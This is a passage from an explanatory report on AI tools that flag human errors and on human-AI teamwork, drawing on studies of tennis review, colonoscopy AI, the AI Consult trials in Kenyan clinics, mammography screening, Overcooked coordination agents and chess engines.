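| With review, before corrections | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| With review, after corrections | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

Officials did not become more careless when their calls could be reviewed. Adjusted for differences between the matches, their own error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the type of error shifted. The rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 points, from about 25 percent, for balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, while the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it.

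A likely reason is that a mistaken "out" call is more awkward to correct. An "out" call stops play, so if it proves wrong, the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may argue. Reversing a mistaken "in" call during a rally settles who won the point. Within a match, officials also called more of the later close balls "in" after a public reversal of an "out" call, and more of them "out" after a reversal of an "in" call.

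This reaction isn't necessarily a sign of learning. An official who calls more close balls "in" will make fewer mistaken "out" calls without getting better at seeing where the ball lands. Officials got worse on the fastest shots, with the error rate for serves within 20 mm of a line rising by 7.3 points.

The tournaments did not adopt review at random, so something else could have caused part of the shift. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments observed both with and without review, the shift was about a third smaller and no longer statistically significant. The changes within matches make their explanation more plausible, although players chose which calls to challenge.

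Predictions of what a flagging agent will achieve have to allow for changes in the mistakes people make. If the officials had kept making the same mistakes as before, review would have left 10.2 errors per 100 close calls, but it left 9.0. Review therefore did more good than expected if both types of error are equally bad, but less if a mistaken "in" call is more than about four times as bad as a mistaken "out" call. Similarly, if a hospital flags only missed diagnoses, its doctors might begin to order too many tests.

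### Do people lose skill?

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes three ways working with an AI could damage a person's abilities. Deskilling is losing a skill the person already has. Never-skilling is failing to develop a skill because the AI does the work the person would have learned it from. Mis-skilling is learning the AI's mistakes.

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from four colonoscopy centers in Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centers began using an AI that marks polyps on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

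The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancer. That share fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The drop remained when they adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

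But the AI may not have caused it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with the AI. Busier doctors may have been tired or in a hurry. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to Poland suspending its screening program, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists. The new patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the adjustment missed. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the season had changed.

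Another reason for doubt is that even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of colonoscopies, below the 28.4 percent they had achieved before the AI arrived. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would explain this if it had lowered the rate both with and without the AI. Or the AI may not have fully made up for the doctors' reduced attention. The difference is also small enough to be due to chance.

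Osmani also doubts that doctors averaging over 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months. They may just have changed their habits. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors with an AI may spend less effort on spotting polyps and more on other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and two coauthors described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

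### Do flags teach?

Pedersen and colleagues expected the opposite, that doctors would get better with an AI and stay better without it. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Seven of the doctors were fairly inexperienced. The table shows how often each group found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
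|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on, but there is no clear evidence that it taught them anything. They seem to have kept more than half of their improvement in the last phase, but the group's average was higher partly because the three doctors who had found polyps least often at the start performed only 56 of the 476 colonoscopies. When the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 1.03 times the odds at the start (confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). This figure is not adjusted for the patients' age, and those in the last phase were older, which makes polyps more likely.

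The experienced doctors did not clearly get worse either. After the AI was removed, their odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times the original odds, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That range excludes the Polish study's best estimate of 0.69, but a smaller loss of skill remains possible. Unlike the Polish study, the Norwegian one also counted polyps that were not adenomas and left out small ones.

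Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once people get used to working alone again. Such a recovery would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill.

The results for the inexperienced doctors are harder to interpret because beginners normally improve with practice. On average, their last phase came 17 months after their first. If they would have improved in that time without an AI, a flat result could hide some never-skilling. Pedersen and colleagues mention a three-year study in which doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster after an AI was introduced, while weaker ones did not, but that study has the same problem. A comparison group that trains without the AI over the same period would solve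 it.

### Remedies and their costs

Having people decide before they see the AI's view can reduce over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) offers some related evidence from 17 people who searched for targets in a drone simulation. One AI marked each object as a target or non-target immediately, and another did so after a delay. When the marks were wrong, people identified 50.2 percent of the objects correctly with the fast AI and 61.1 percent with the slow one.

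The slow AI was also more accurate in general, which should have made people trust it more and follow its wrong marks more often. They followed them less often, so the delay may have helped by giving people time to form their own impression. The experiment was small, and it did not require anyone to record a decision first.

In the X-ray study, wrong AI opinions made people less accurate even though they had given their own reading first. Deciding first also takes time. If writing down an initial decision takes 20 seconds, a doctor who sees 60 patients a day spends 20 minutes on it. With a flagging agent, this step usually adds little time, because the person has to make a decision anyway before the agent can check it.

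Another possible remedy is to make people give reasons. For example, hospitals could require doctors to explain each override. This would discourage careless overrides, but it would also make agreeing with the AI easier than disagreeing, even when the AI is wrong. Allan Tucker, another expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, worries that doctors may already see agreement as the safer choice, because they would have to defend overruling the AI if they turned out to be wrong. The umpires seem to have responded to a similar imbalance by avoiding the call that was more awkward to reverse. A fairer rule would require a reason whether the doctor keeps the original decision or changes it. That would take more time, so it makes sense only for flags about serious harm. Doctors in a hurry may also type whatever gets them past the screen.

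The AI could also give reasons. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* warns that explanations sometimes make people trust wrong recommendations more. So the most useful explanation is one the person can check quickly. A chess player can check a warning about checkmate by looking at the move that delivers it, and a doctor can check an allergy warning against the patient's record. An AI that only lists the factors behind its risk estimate gives the doctor much less to check.

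To protect people's skills, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. While the AI was on, the inexperienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in about 8 more of every 100 patients than they had before, so some real patients might lose that benefit on a practice day without it. Simulated cases avoid this risk but take up working time. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so their patients would lose little on a practice day.

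## An error-flagging tool tested in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult is one of the first flagging agents built on a language model to be tested in a randomized trial with real patients. It checks the work of clinical officers at Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers diagnose and prescribe on their own after three years of study and an internship, though they are not physicians. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, one of them says her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to consult.

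### How AI Consult works

The first version of Penda's tool, introduced in 2024, ran only when the officer clicked a button. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that officers used it in only about 60 percent of visits. The next version, which both main studies tested, runs automatically.

The officer types notes into the patient's electronic record during the visit. Each time the officer moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model's instructions include a summary of Kenyan guidelines, facts about Penda's clinics and examples of good responses. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

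Green appears as a check mark and means the model found no problem. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer then decides whether to change anything, and the model rechecks the notes after any change.

A clinical officer named Vyonne Njeri told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold. A yellow alert from the tool pointed out his fast heart rate and suggested that she check his heart. When she did, she heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

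Penda had to experiment with when to run the check. It first ran it when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda also had to make red alerts harder to trigger. Early versions raised them for real gaps in the patient's history that officers could have filled only by writing far more than they normally do. Keeping the original threshold would have risked alert fatigue.

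### The first study

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran without showing its alerts, so the researchers could see which ones it would have raised. Korom and colleagues report a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups in their table add up to 39,579, probably because someone swapped two digits.

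A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The table shows how much less often the physicians found errors in notes by officers who had the tool. During the first month, Penda trained officers but did little to encourage them to use it. The main period began in March.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the main period (95% interval) |
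|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Tests ordered | 14% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% (7 to 18) |

These are relative reductions. Korom and colleagues also report that the tool prevented one treatment error in about every 14 visits, which implies that the error rate fell from about 57 to 49 percent. So the physicians still found a treatment error in roughly half the visits where the officer had the tool.

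The physicians often disagreed with each other. Their agreement on whether a treatment contained an error was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement usually makes a real difference between groups harder to detect and seldom creates a false one, so it is not a strong reason to doubt the result.

A more serious problem is that the physicians saw only the notes, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. By the end of the study, officers with the tool typically wrote about 600 characters per visit, and those without it wrote about 490.

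### Encouraging officers to use it

In the first month, officers often left red alerts unresolved. Penda counted a visit as "left in red" if the model's last response in any category was red. At the start, 35 to 40 percent of visits in each group were left in red, even though only one group could see the alerts.

In March, Penda began actively promoting the tool. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how they used it, and coaches contacted officers who rarely responded. Each officer also learned their own left-in-red rate and how it compared with their peers' rates. The rate fell to 20 percent among officers with the tool and stayed near 40 percent among the others.

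Encouragement may not explain all of the improvement. During the first month, Penda also made the tool faster and removed some inappropriate alerts, such as those for missing blood pressure readings in children. Ranking officers by their unresolved alerts also rewards them for clearing alerts even when the model is wrong.

Officers with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red in at least one category fell from 45 to 35 percent, while it stayed between 45 and 50 percent in the other group. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that officers learned to avoid common mistakes. That is plausible, but officers may also have learned what to write in a note to avoid a red alert. Testing officers with the tool switched off would help separate the two explanations.

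The colors were related to treatment errors, but imperfectly. The physicians found such errors in 68 percent of visits left in red for treatment, 54 percent of those left in yellow and 34 percent of those left in green. By their standard, about a third of the red treatments contained no error. The color had no clear relationship to errors in the choice of tests.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of patients treated by officers with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the other patients. This difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than four in ten patients answered the follow-up call.

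OpenAI made the tool's underlying model, paid for the study, selected the physician raters and helped analyze and report the results. Seven of the 18 authors worked there. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) adds that the company advised Penda on developing the tool further. The raters didn't know which group they were rating, which limits how much OpenAI's involvement could have influenced their ratings, but the result needed testing by people with less at stake.

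### The randomized trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran that test at all 16 clinics, with patients' health as the main outcome, and reported it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. Agweyu and colleagues say OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

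The trial randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. Between April and July 2025 they saw 9,691 patients who had agreed to take part. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, then decided which cases counted as treatment failures. A failure could be a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to a hospital, or a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a death.

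Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of other cases, so the unadjusted odds ratio is (102/4,591) / (94/4,560), or about 1.08. But the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, which means lower odds of failure with the tool.

The two ratios can point in opposite directions if the groups worked in different places. Here is an invented example with two clinics, one of which sees sicker patients:

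| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 48 of 1,600 fail (3%) | 16 of 400 fail (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 fail (0.75%) | 16 of 1,600 fail (1%) |
| Both clinics | 51 of 2,000 fail (2.55%) | 32 of 2,000 fail (1.6%) |

The failure rate is a quarter lower with the tool in each clinic, but higher overall, because most of the patients treated with the tool went to the clinic where failures are more common with or without it. An adjusted analysis accounts for this by comparing patients within the same clinic.

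Something similar probably happened in the trial. The researchers randomized officers rather than patients, and the officers were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. The adjusted ratio is the fairer comparison because it accounts for differences between clinics and between individual officers.

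The estimate is also imprecise because the 196 failures work out to only about 12 per clinic and 2 per officer. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the tool could have cut the odds of failure by almost half or raised them slightly. The "23% decrease in treatment failures" that NPR reported refers to the adjusted odds, and the actual number of failures was higher with the tool.

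Clinic-level estimates favored the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. The method pulls a clinic's estimate toward the overall average when the clinic has few failures, so these 14 results are not independent evidence for the tool.

The panel also reviewed notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for diagnosis, 1.68 times for the completeness of the note and 1.71 times for the treatment plan. The tool cost about 4 cents per patient in model fees, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. Hospitalizations and deaths were rare in both groups (14 patients with the tool and 17 without), but a trial this size could easily miss a rare harm.

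### What officers did with the red alerts

The panel examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated the advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4 percent of cases, mostly so in 42.4 percent, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2 percent. The panel then judged whether the officer's response was justified.

| Officer's response to the advice | Cases | Response justified, according to the panel |
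|---|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed part of it | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

Officers fully followed 19.5 percent of the alerts and did not follow 23.2 percent at all. In the flagging formula, *h* was between about 0.2 and 0.77, depending on how much it helps to follow part of the advice.

The panel may have judged the officers too harshly. Physicians who have just rated advice as safe may be inclined to fault anyone who ignored it. They also weren't present at the visits, so they may have missed good reasons for ignoring it, such as a patient being unable to pay for a recommended test. Still, reasons like this seem unlikely to explain most of the 716 responses that the panel considered unjustified.

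An audit of the older, on-request version raised the opposite worry, that officers follow bad advice too readily. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits from 2024. The model made a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 of them (7.8 percent), and officers adopted at least part of it in 67 of those (58 percent). By contrast, the model's advice led officers to reduce the risk in only 118 (22 percent) of the 547 visits in which their first notes raised a safety concern.

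These percentages are hard to compare. When the researchers rechecked the recommendations rated most dangerous, they found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the officer had already chosen. An officer can "adopt" that kind of advice by doing nothing, whereas following good advice usually requires a change. Follow-up reviews found no patients injured by the harmful recommendations.

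### Better plans without clearly better outcomes

The panel clearly preferred the plans that officers made with AI Consult, but the trial did not show that patients did better. One reason is that treatment failures were rare. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2 percent to 1 percent, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that only comments on notes.

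In the first study, the tool reduced treatment errors by about 13 percent, which gives a rough idea of the effect to expect. If every treatment failure resulted from such an error, and the errors the tool prevents were as dangerous as the rest, failures would also fall by about 13 percent, from 20 to about 17.5 per 1,000 patients. A study would need roughly 135,000 patients to detect that drop reliably, based on the standard sample-size formula and the trial's own allowance for clustering. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, gave NPR a similar figure, about 139,000.

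The true effect could be smaller still, because many patients in primary care recover whatever the officer does. Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. A child with a cold who is wrongly given an antibiotic, for example, will probably still be well within 14 days. The effect could also be larger, if red alerts mostly catch the most dangerous errors.

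Patients may respond badly to better care. In the first study, 12.3 percent of those who received only appropriate medications went elsewhere for more care, compared with 7.9 percent of those who received an inappropriate one. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were happier when they got the medicine they expected. If an officer withholds an antibiotic because of AI Consult, a dissatisfied patient may come back, and a return visit with unresolved symptoms can count as a treatment failure.

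Partial adherence must also have weakened the effect, and the trial added no incentives to use the tool. The comparison group may have been unusually good, too. The trial began four days after the first study ended, in the same company, so some officers in that group had probably already used the tool for months. If they had learned from it, the difference between the groups would be smaller.

Another possibility is that the tool improved the notes more than the care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of this at two clinics in Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a plan for each and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined and treated each patient. For 491 patients, the physician also compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

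Academic physicians who read only the written records rated the revised plans more highly, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. The feedback led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have come back negative, but also to add tests for anemia and urinary infections that were negative. The workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

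The Nigerian health workers had less clinical training than Kenyan clinical officers, and many of their patients were outside their usual scope of work, so the tool in Kenya may have done more good. But the Kenyan trial has a similar pattern. The researchers found no clear improvement in specific decisions. Among patients with a high fever, for instance, officers used antibiotics correctly in 42 percent of cases with the tool and 46 percent without it. The numbers were small, so the researchers could have missed a real improvement. Even so, the higher ratings for treatment plans are weaker evidence of better treatment than they first appear.

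The trial also used GPT-4o, which was out of date by the time the results appeared in June 2026. A newer model would probably catch more of the errors that GPT-4o missed. It would have less room to make the red alerts safer, since the panel already approved of about 92 percent of them. A better model would also not by itself get officers to act on its advice.

### An extra reader in breast screening

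In breast screening, by contrast, someone other than the original decision-maker responds to the AI's flag. In standard double reading, two people examine each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. An AI can then check the same images as an extra reader. If it flags a woman the human readers would not recall, an experienced radiologist reviews the case.

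Kheiron, which sells such a system, reports on its use with 3,746 women in Hungary in 2021. Double reading led to 250 recalls and found 47 cancers. The AI flagged another 396 women. Reviewing those cases uncovered six more cancers, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Evaluation underlines value of breast AI as extra reader*, so about 1.5 percent of the flags led to one. In a simulation with a less sensitive setting, the AI flagged 89 women, 307 fewer, and its flags still included five of the six cancers.

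A Kenyan officer would soon ignore a tool that was wrong this often. The same error rate was workable in Hungary because reviewing flags was the radiologist's task and no patient was waiting in the room. The radiologist also had the same image as the AI, while AI Consult receives only what the officer has written down.

Even so, reviewers reject some correct flags. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested an AI in place of the second human reader, using past images from 50,000 women in the UK. The radiologists who settled disagreements rejected many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it for some women whose cancers were found only later.

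Researchers can measure the benefits of screening more easily, because a biopsy shows whether a flagged woman has cancer. Large programs also have enough cases to detect small differences. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covered 463,094 women in Germany and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support, compared with 5.7 without it. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Finding more cancers also doesn't necessarily improve patients' health, since some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm.

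## Building a partner around a model of the person

The officers who used AI Consult fully followed only about a fifth of its red alerts, although the panel approved of the advice in most of them. A good partner evidently needs to know what the other person will do as well as what the right answer is, and an agent that copies the person's decisions can supply that knowledge. Builders can let a second AI practice with the copy, or use the copy to predict which advice a person will accept.

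### Why a strong player can be a poor teammate

Many of the strongest game-playing AIs learn through self-play, in which an agent plays against copies of itself. This works well in competitive games, because an agent prepared for a perfect opponent wins more easily against a weaker one. In a cooperative game, however, a partner's mistakes hurt both players.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, the AI picks a branch that guarantees it 3 points against a perfect opponent, and it gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it picks the branch where a perfect partner would earn them both 8 points, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1, the worst result in the game.

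Agents that train together also develop private conventions. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players cannot see their own cards, so they give each other hints about them. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was safe to play, which a human partner would not know.

### Cooking with a copy

To study the problem, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. One of the five kitchens has a ring-shaped corridor, where the cooks block each other unless both walk around it in the same direction.

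The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and divided the records in half. They trained a simple agent on each half to copy the players. One agent became a practice partner, and the other stood in for a new person during tests. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a third agent to earn as many points as possible with the practice partner. In most kitchens, the third agent started with self-play and moved gradually to the practice partner, because agents that started with a competent partner tended to let it do all the work.

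Self-play agents did much worse with the stand-in than they had with copies of themselves. The agent that had practiced with a copy of human behavior did considerably better, and was also a better teammate than the copy itself. An agent that trains with such a copy can learn what works well alongside people, rather than just reproducing what they do.

Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one of three agents. One agent had learned by self-play, one had trained in a small group of AI agents, and one had practiced with the human copy. The agent that practiced with the human copy earned the most points in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of the other two agents in the remaining two. In some kitchens, it did better with a person than two people did together.

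The advantage over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but only after the researchers removed games in which people seemed to be testing the AI instead of cooking, such as by getting in its way. With those games included, it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The gap was also smaller than in the simulations, probably because people adapt. In the ring, for example, the self-play agents stuck to one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

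Practicing with the copy helped less in the two kitchens where it predicted people poorly. The researchers also tried an agent that calculated its best plan assuming its partner would act exactly like the practice copy. When paired with the stand-in, which behaved slightly differently, the agent often got stuck repeating the same useless actions for the rest of the game.

### Human data or just variety?

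Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. The copy acted more randomly than a self-play agent, so training with it may have prepared their agent for surprises in general, whether or not the copy resembled a person. They thought this unlikely, but later work has made it look more plausible.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved each one at three stages: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. They then trained a new agent to cook with all 96 saved versions, a method they call Fictitious Co-Play. Agents that train separately settle on different habits, and the early versions resemble unskilled players.

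In a study with 114 people, teams with the new agent delivered more soups than teams with any of the alternatives, including an agent that had practiced with a human copy. People also preferred the new agent, though their preference for it over the copy-trained agent was only just significant (p = 0.047). Practicing with unskilled partners as well as fully trained ones, rather than only fully trained ones, raised the team's deliveries in tests with a simulated human from 4.7 to 10.6 per game. Using more than 32 separately trained agents hardly helped.

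However, the human copy in this comparison had little data to learn from. The researchers recorded five games per kitchen, compared with about 16 in the earlier study, and used only half of that data for the practice partner. Their result shows that varied AI partners can be better than a copy built from a small amount of data.

In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found, by contrast, that agents trained on human data did better in tests with people than agents trained with simulated partners, especially in a new and more complicated kitchen. They also trained a model to represent the range of playing styles in a set of records and generate new partners by blending those styles. This improved results whether the records came from people or simulations.

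Partners who differ only in skill and habits all have the goal of scoring points, but people may want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. The Fictitious Co-Play agent kept adding onions, which ruined the soup and earned nothing.

Agents can also fail to do the work their partner leaves undone. *PopGen* (2026) reports tests with simulated partners that could only do part of the job. When the partner served soup but never fetched an onion, a self-play agent didn't fetch any either, so there was nothing to serve. An agent trained with more varied partners put about five onions in the pot per game.

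The most recent of these methods varies the kitchens as well as the partners. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in computer-generated kitchens and tested it with 73 people in two kitchens it had never seen. It scored higher than five other agents, and the participants rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating.

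During training, this agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which is hard to do without anticipating the partner. The agent's internal activity carried information about how skilled the partner was. In one situation, it used its last onion to complete a soup when the partner was weak, but dropped the onion in the nearest pot when the partner was good enough to finish that soup. It had learned a rough model of its partner without human data. None of the six agents trained on such data, so the study doesn't show whether it would have helped further.

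Team scores in Overcooked can also be misleading, because a capable agent can do most of the cooking alone. In a study reported in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people gradually took over more of the deliveries from their AI partner, with no visible change in the team's score. Measures such as the number of collisions help to distinguish good teamwork from one player's skill. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), which tested another method on 40 people, found that collisions per delivery fell as scores rose.

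### Staying close to human play

Builders can also start with human habits and let the agent depart from them only when it has something to gain. This is called human-regularized training. The agent tries to maximize:

expected result − λ × distance from human play

A copying agent supplies the estimate of human play. The distance is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the agent chooses each option as often as people do and grows as their choices diverge. The number λ (lambda) sets how strongly the distance counts. For a single decision, the best solution has a simple form:

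probability of an option ∝ (how often people choose it) × e^(value of the option / λ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose that people in the ring-shaped kitchen walk clockwise 90 percent of the time. If both directions are equally good, the agent also walks clockwise 90 percent of the time, so it keeps the human convention. If walking counterclockwise is worth one point more, the agent walks counterclockwise 23 percent of the time with λ = 1 and 94 percent of the time with λ = 0.2. The agent never chooses an option that people never choose, however good that option is.

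The method's best-known use is in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. All players move at the same time and need help from rivals to do well, so an agent has to be strong and also understand how people cooperate. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the method to train an agent called Diplodocus for a version of the game without conversation. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games. Diplomacy also rewards tactical skill, so we can't tell from the scores how much of this success came from cooperating well.

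The penalty can also make an agent a better model of people. Ordinary search made the original Maia worse at predicting human moves, but Monroe and colleagues mention a 2022 study that adapted the search and slightly improved predictions.

### Chess teammates

Besides "hand and brain" chess, Hamade and colleagues studied a game in which a strong engine and a weaker Maia model share one side of the board. Before each of the team's moves, a coin toss decides which of them will make it, and they cannot consult each other. An ordinary engine is a poor teammate here because Maia may not find the exact moves that the engine's plans require. Ordinary engines give beginners poor advice for the same reason.

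The researchers built agents that take the weaker player into account. One looks a few moves ahead and uses Maia to predict the weaker player's moves. Teams with these agents beat teams with Leela, even though the agents were weaker than Leela at ordinary chess. The result shows that compatibility and strength are different, but the partners were all programs, so it doesn't show how much a person would benefit.

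In another kind of team, both partners suggest a move and the team has to choose between the suggestions. People played this way in a series of "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Teams of a person and a computer, known as centaurs, consistently won, although the programs were already stronger than any human. Centaur players said it helped to know when to trust the machine and when to trust themselves.

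In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) simulated this choice by pairing a Maia model with a version of Leela of similar strength. The pair played 1,000 games against Stockfish, and a "manager" chose between their suggestions when they disagreed about a move. A win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

| Who decided | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
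| Stockfish as manager, shallow search | 0.48 |
| Stockfish as manager, best result with deeper search | 0.50 |
| Manager trained on game results | 0.54 |
| Manager that could simulate how the game would continue | 0.80 |

The Stockfish manager would have scored 0.94 with its deepest search if it had played the games itself. As a manager it scored only about 0.50, and searching deeper hardly helped. Shoresh and Loewenstein think this is because it evaluated each suggestion as if Stockfish would play the rest of the game, when Maia and Leela would. The better manager chose between the two players without being given their suggested moves. It had learned from the results of thousands of disagreements which player to rely on in each kind of position.

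The last row gives a theoretical upper limit that no real manager could match, because its manager knew exactly how the opponent would reply to each move. Some of its success probably came from this foresight rather than from the differences between Maia and Leela.

Choosing well became harder when one partner was much stronger. With a moderately stronger Leela, the trained manager still improved on Leela alone, though by less than the Stockfish manager did. With much stronger versions, neither of those managers helped, but the simulating manager still did, and it rarely chose the weaker player's move. This suggests that a weaker partner can still contribute a few important moves, but that these moves are hard to find. A person working with a far more capable AI may have the same difficulty.

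### Training an adviser for the team's accuracy

When an AI is an adviser rather than a teammate, the person makes the final decision. Builders usually train the adviser to be right as often as possible. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2021), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues argue that builders should instead train it to make the person's final decisions as good as possible, even if that makes the AI alone slightly less accurate.

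Suppose a person would get 80 percent of cases right alone. One AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, but its mistakes are scattered, so the person cannot tell when to doubt it. The person's best policy is to accept everything, and the team gets 90 right. A second AI is right in only 88 of the 100 cases. It clearly marks 30 cases as uncertain and gets 18 of those right, and it gets all of the other 70 right. The person decides the 30 uncertain cases without the AI and gets 24 right, so the team gets 94 right.

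The second AI also makes more work for the person, who has to decide 30 cases to get four more right than with the first AI. Bansal and colleagues therefore include a penalty for the person's effort in the AI's objective. Their calculations on several datasets show that the most accurate AI is not always the best one for the team. The calculations assume that the person decides rationally when to accept the AI's advice, which real people often don't do.

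### Switching between agreeing and correcting

Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, use a different model of the person. They assume that people who feel confident follow their own judgment whatever the AI recommends. People who feel unsure may follow the AI, but how often they do depends on how much it has agreed with them when they were confident:

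chance of following the AI when unsure = 1 − share of confident cases in which it disagrees

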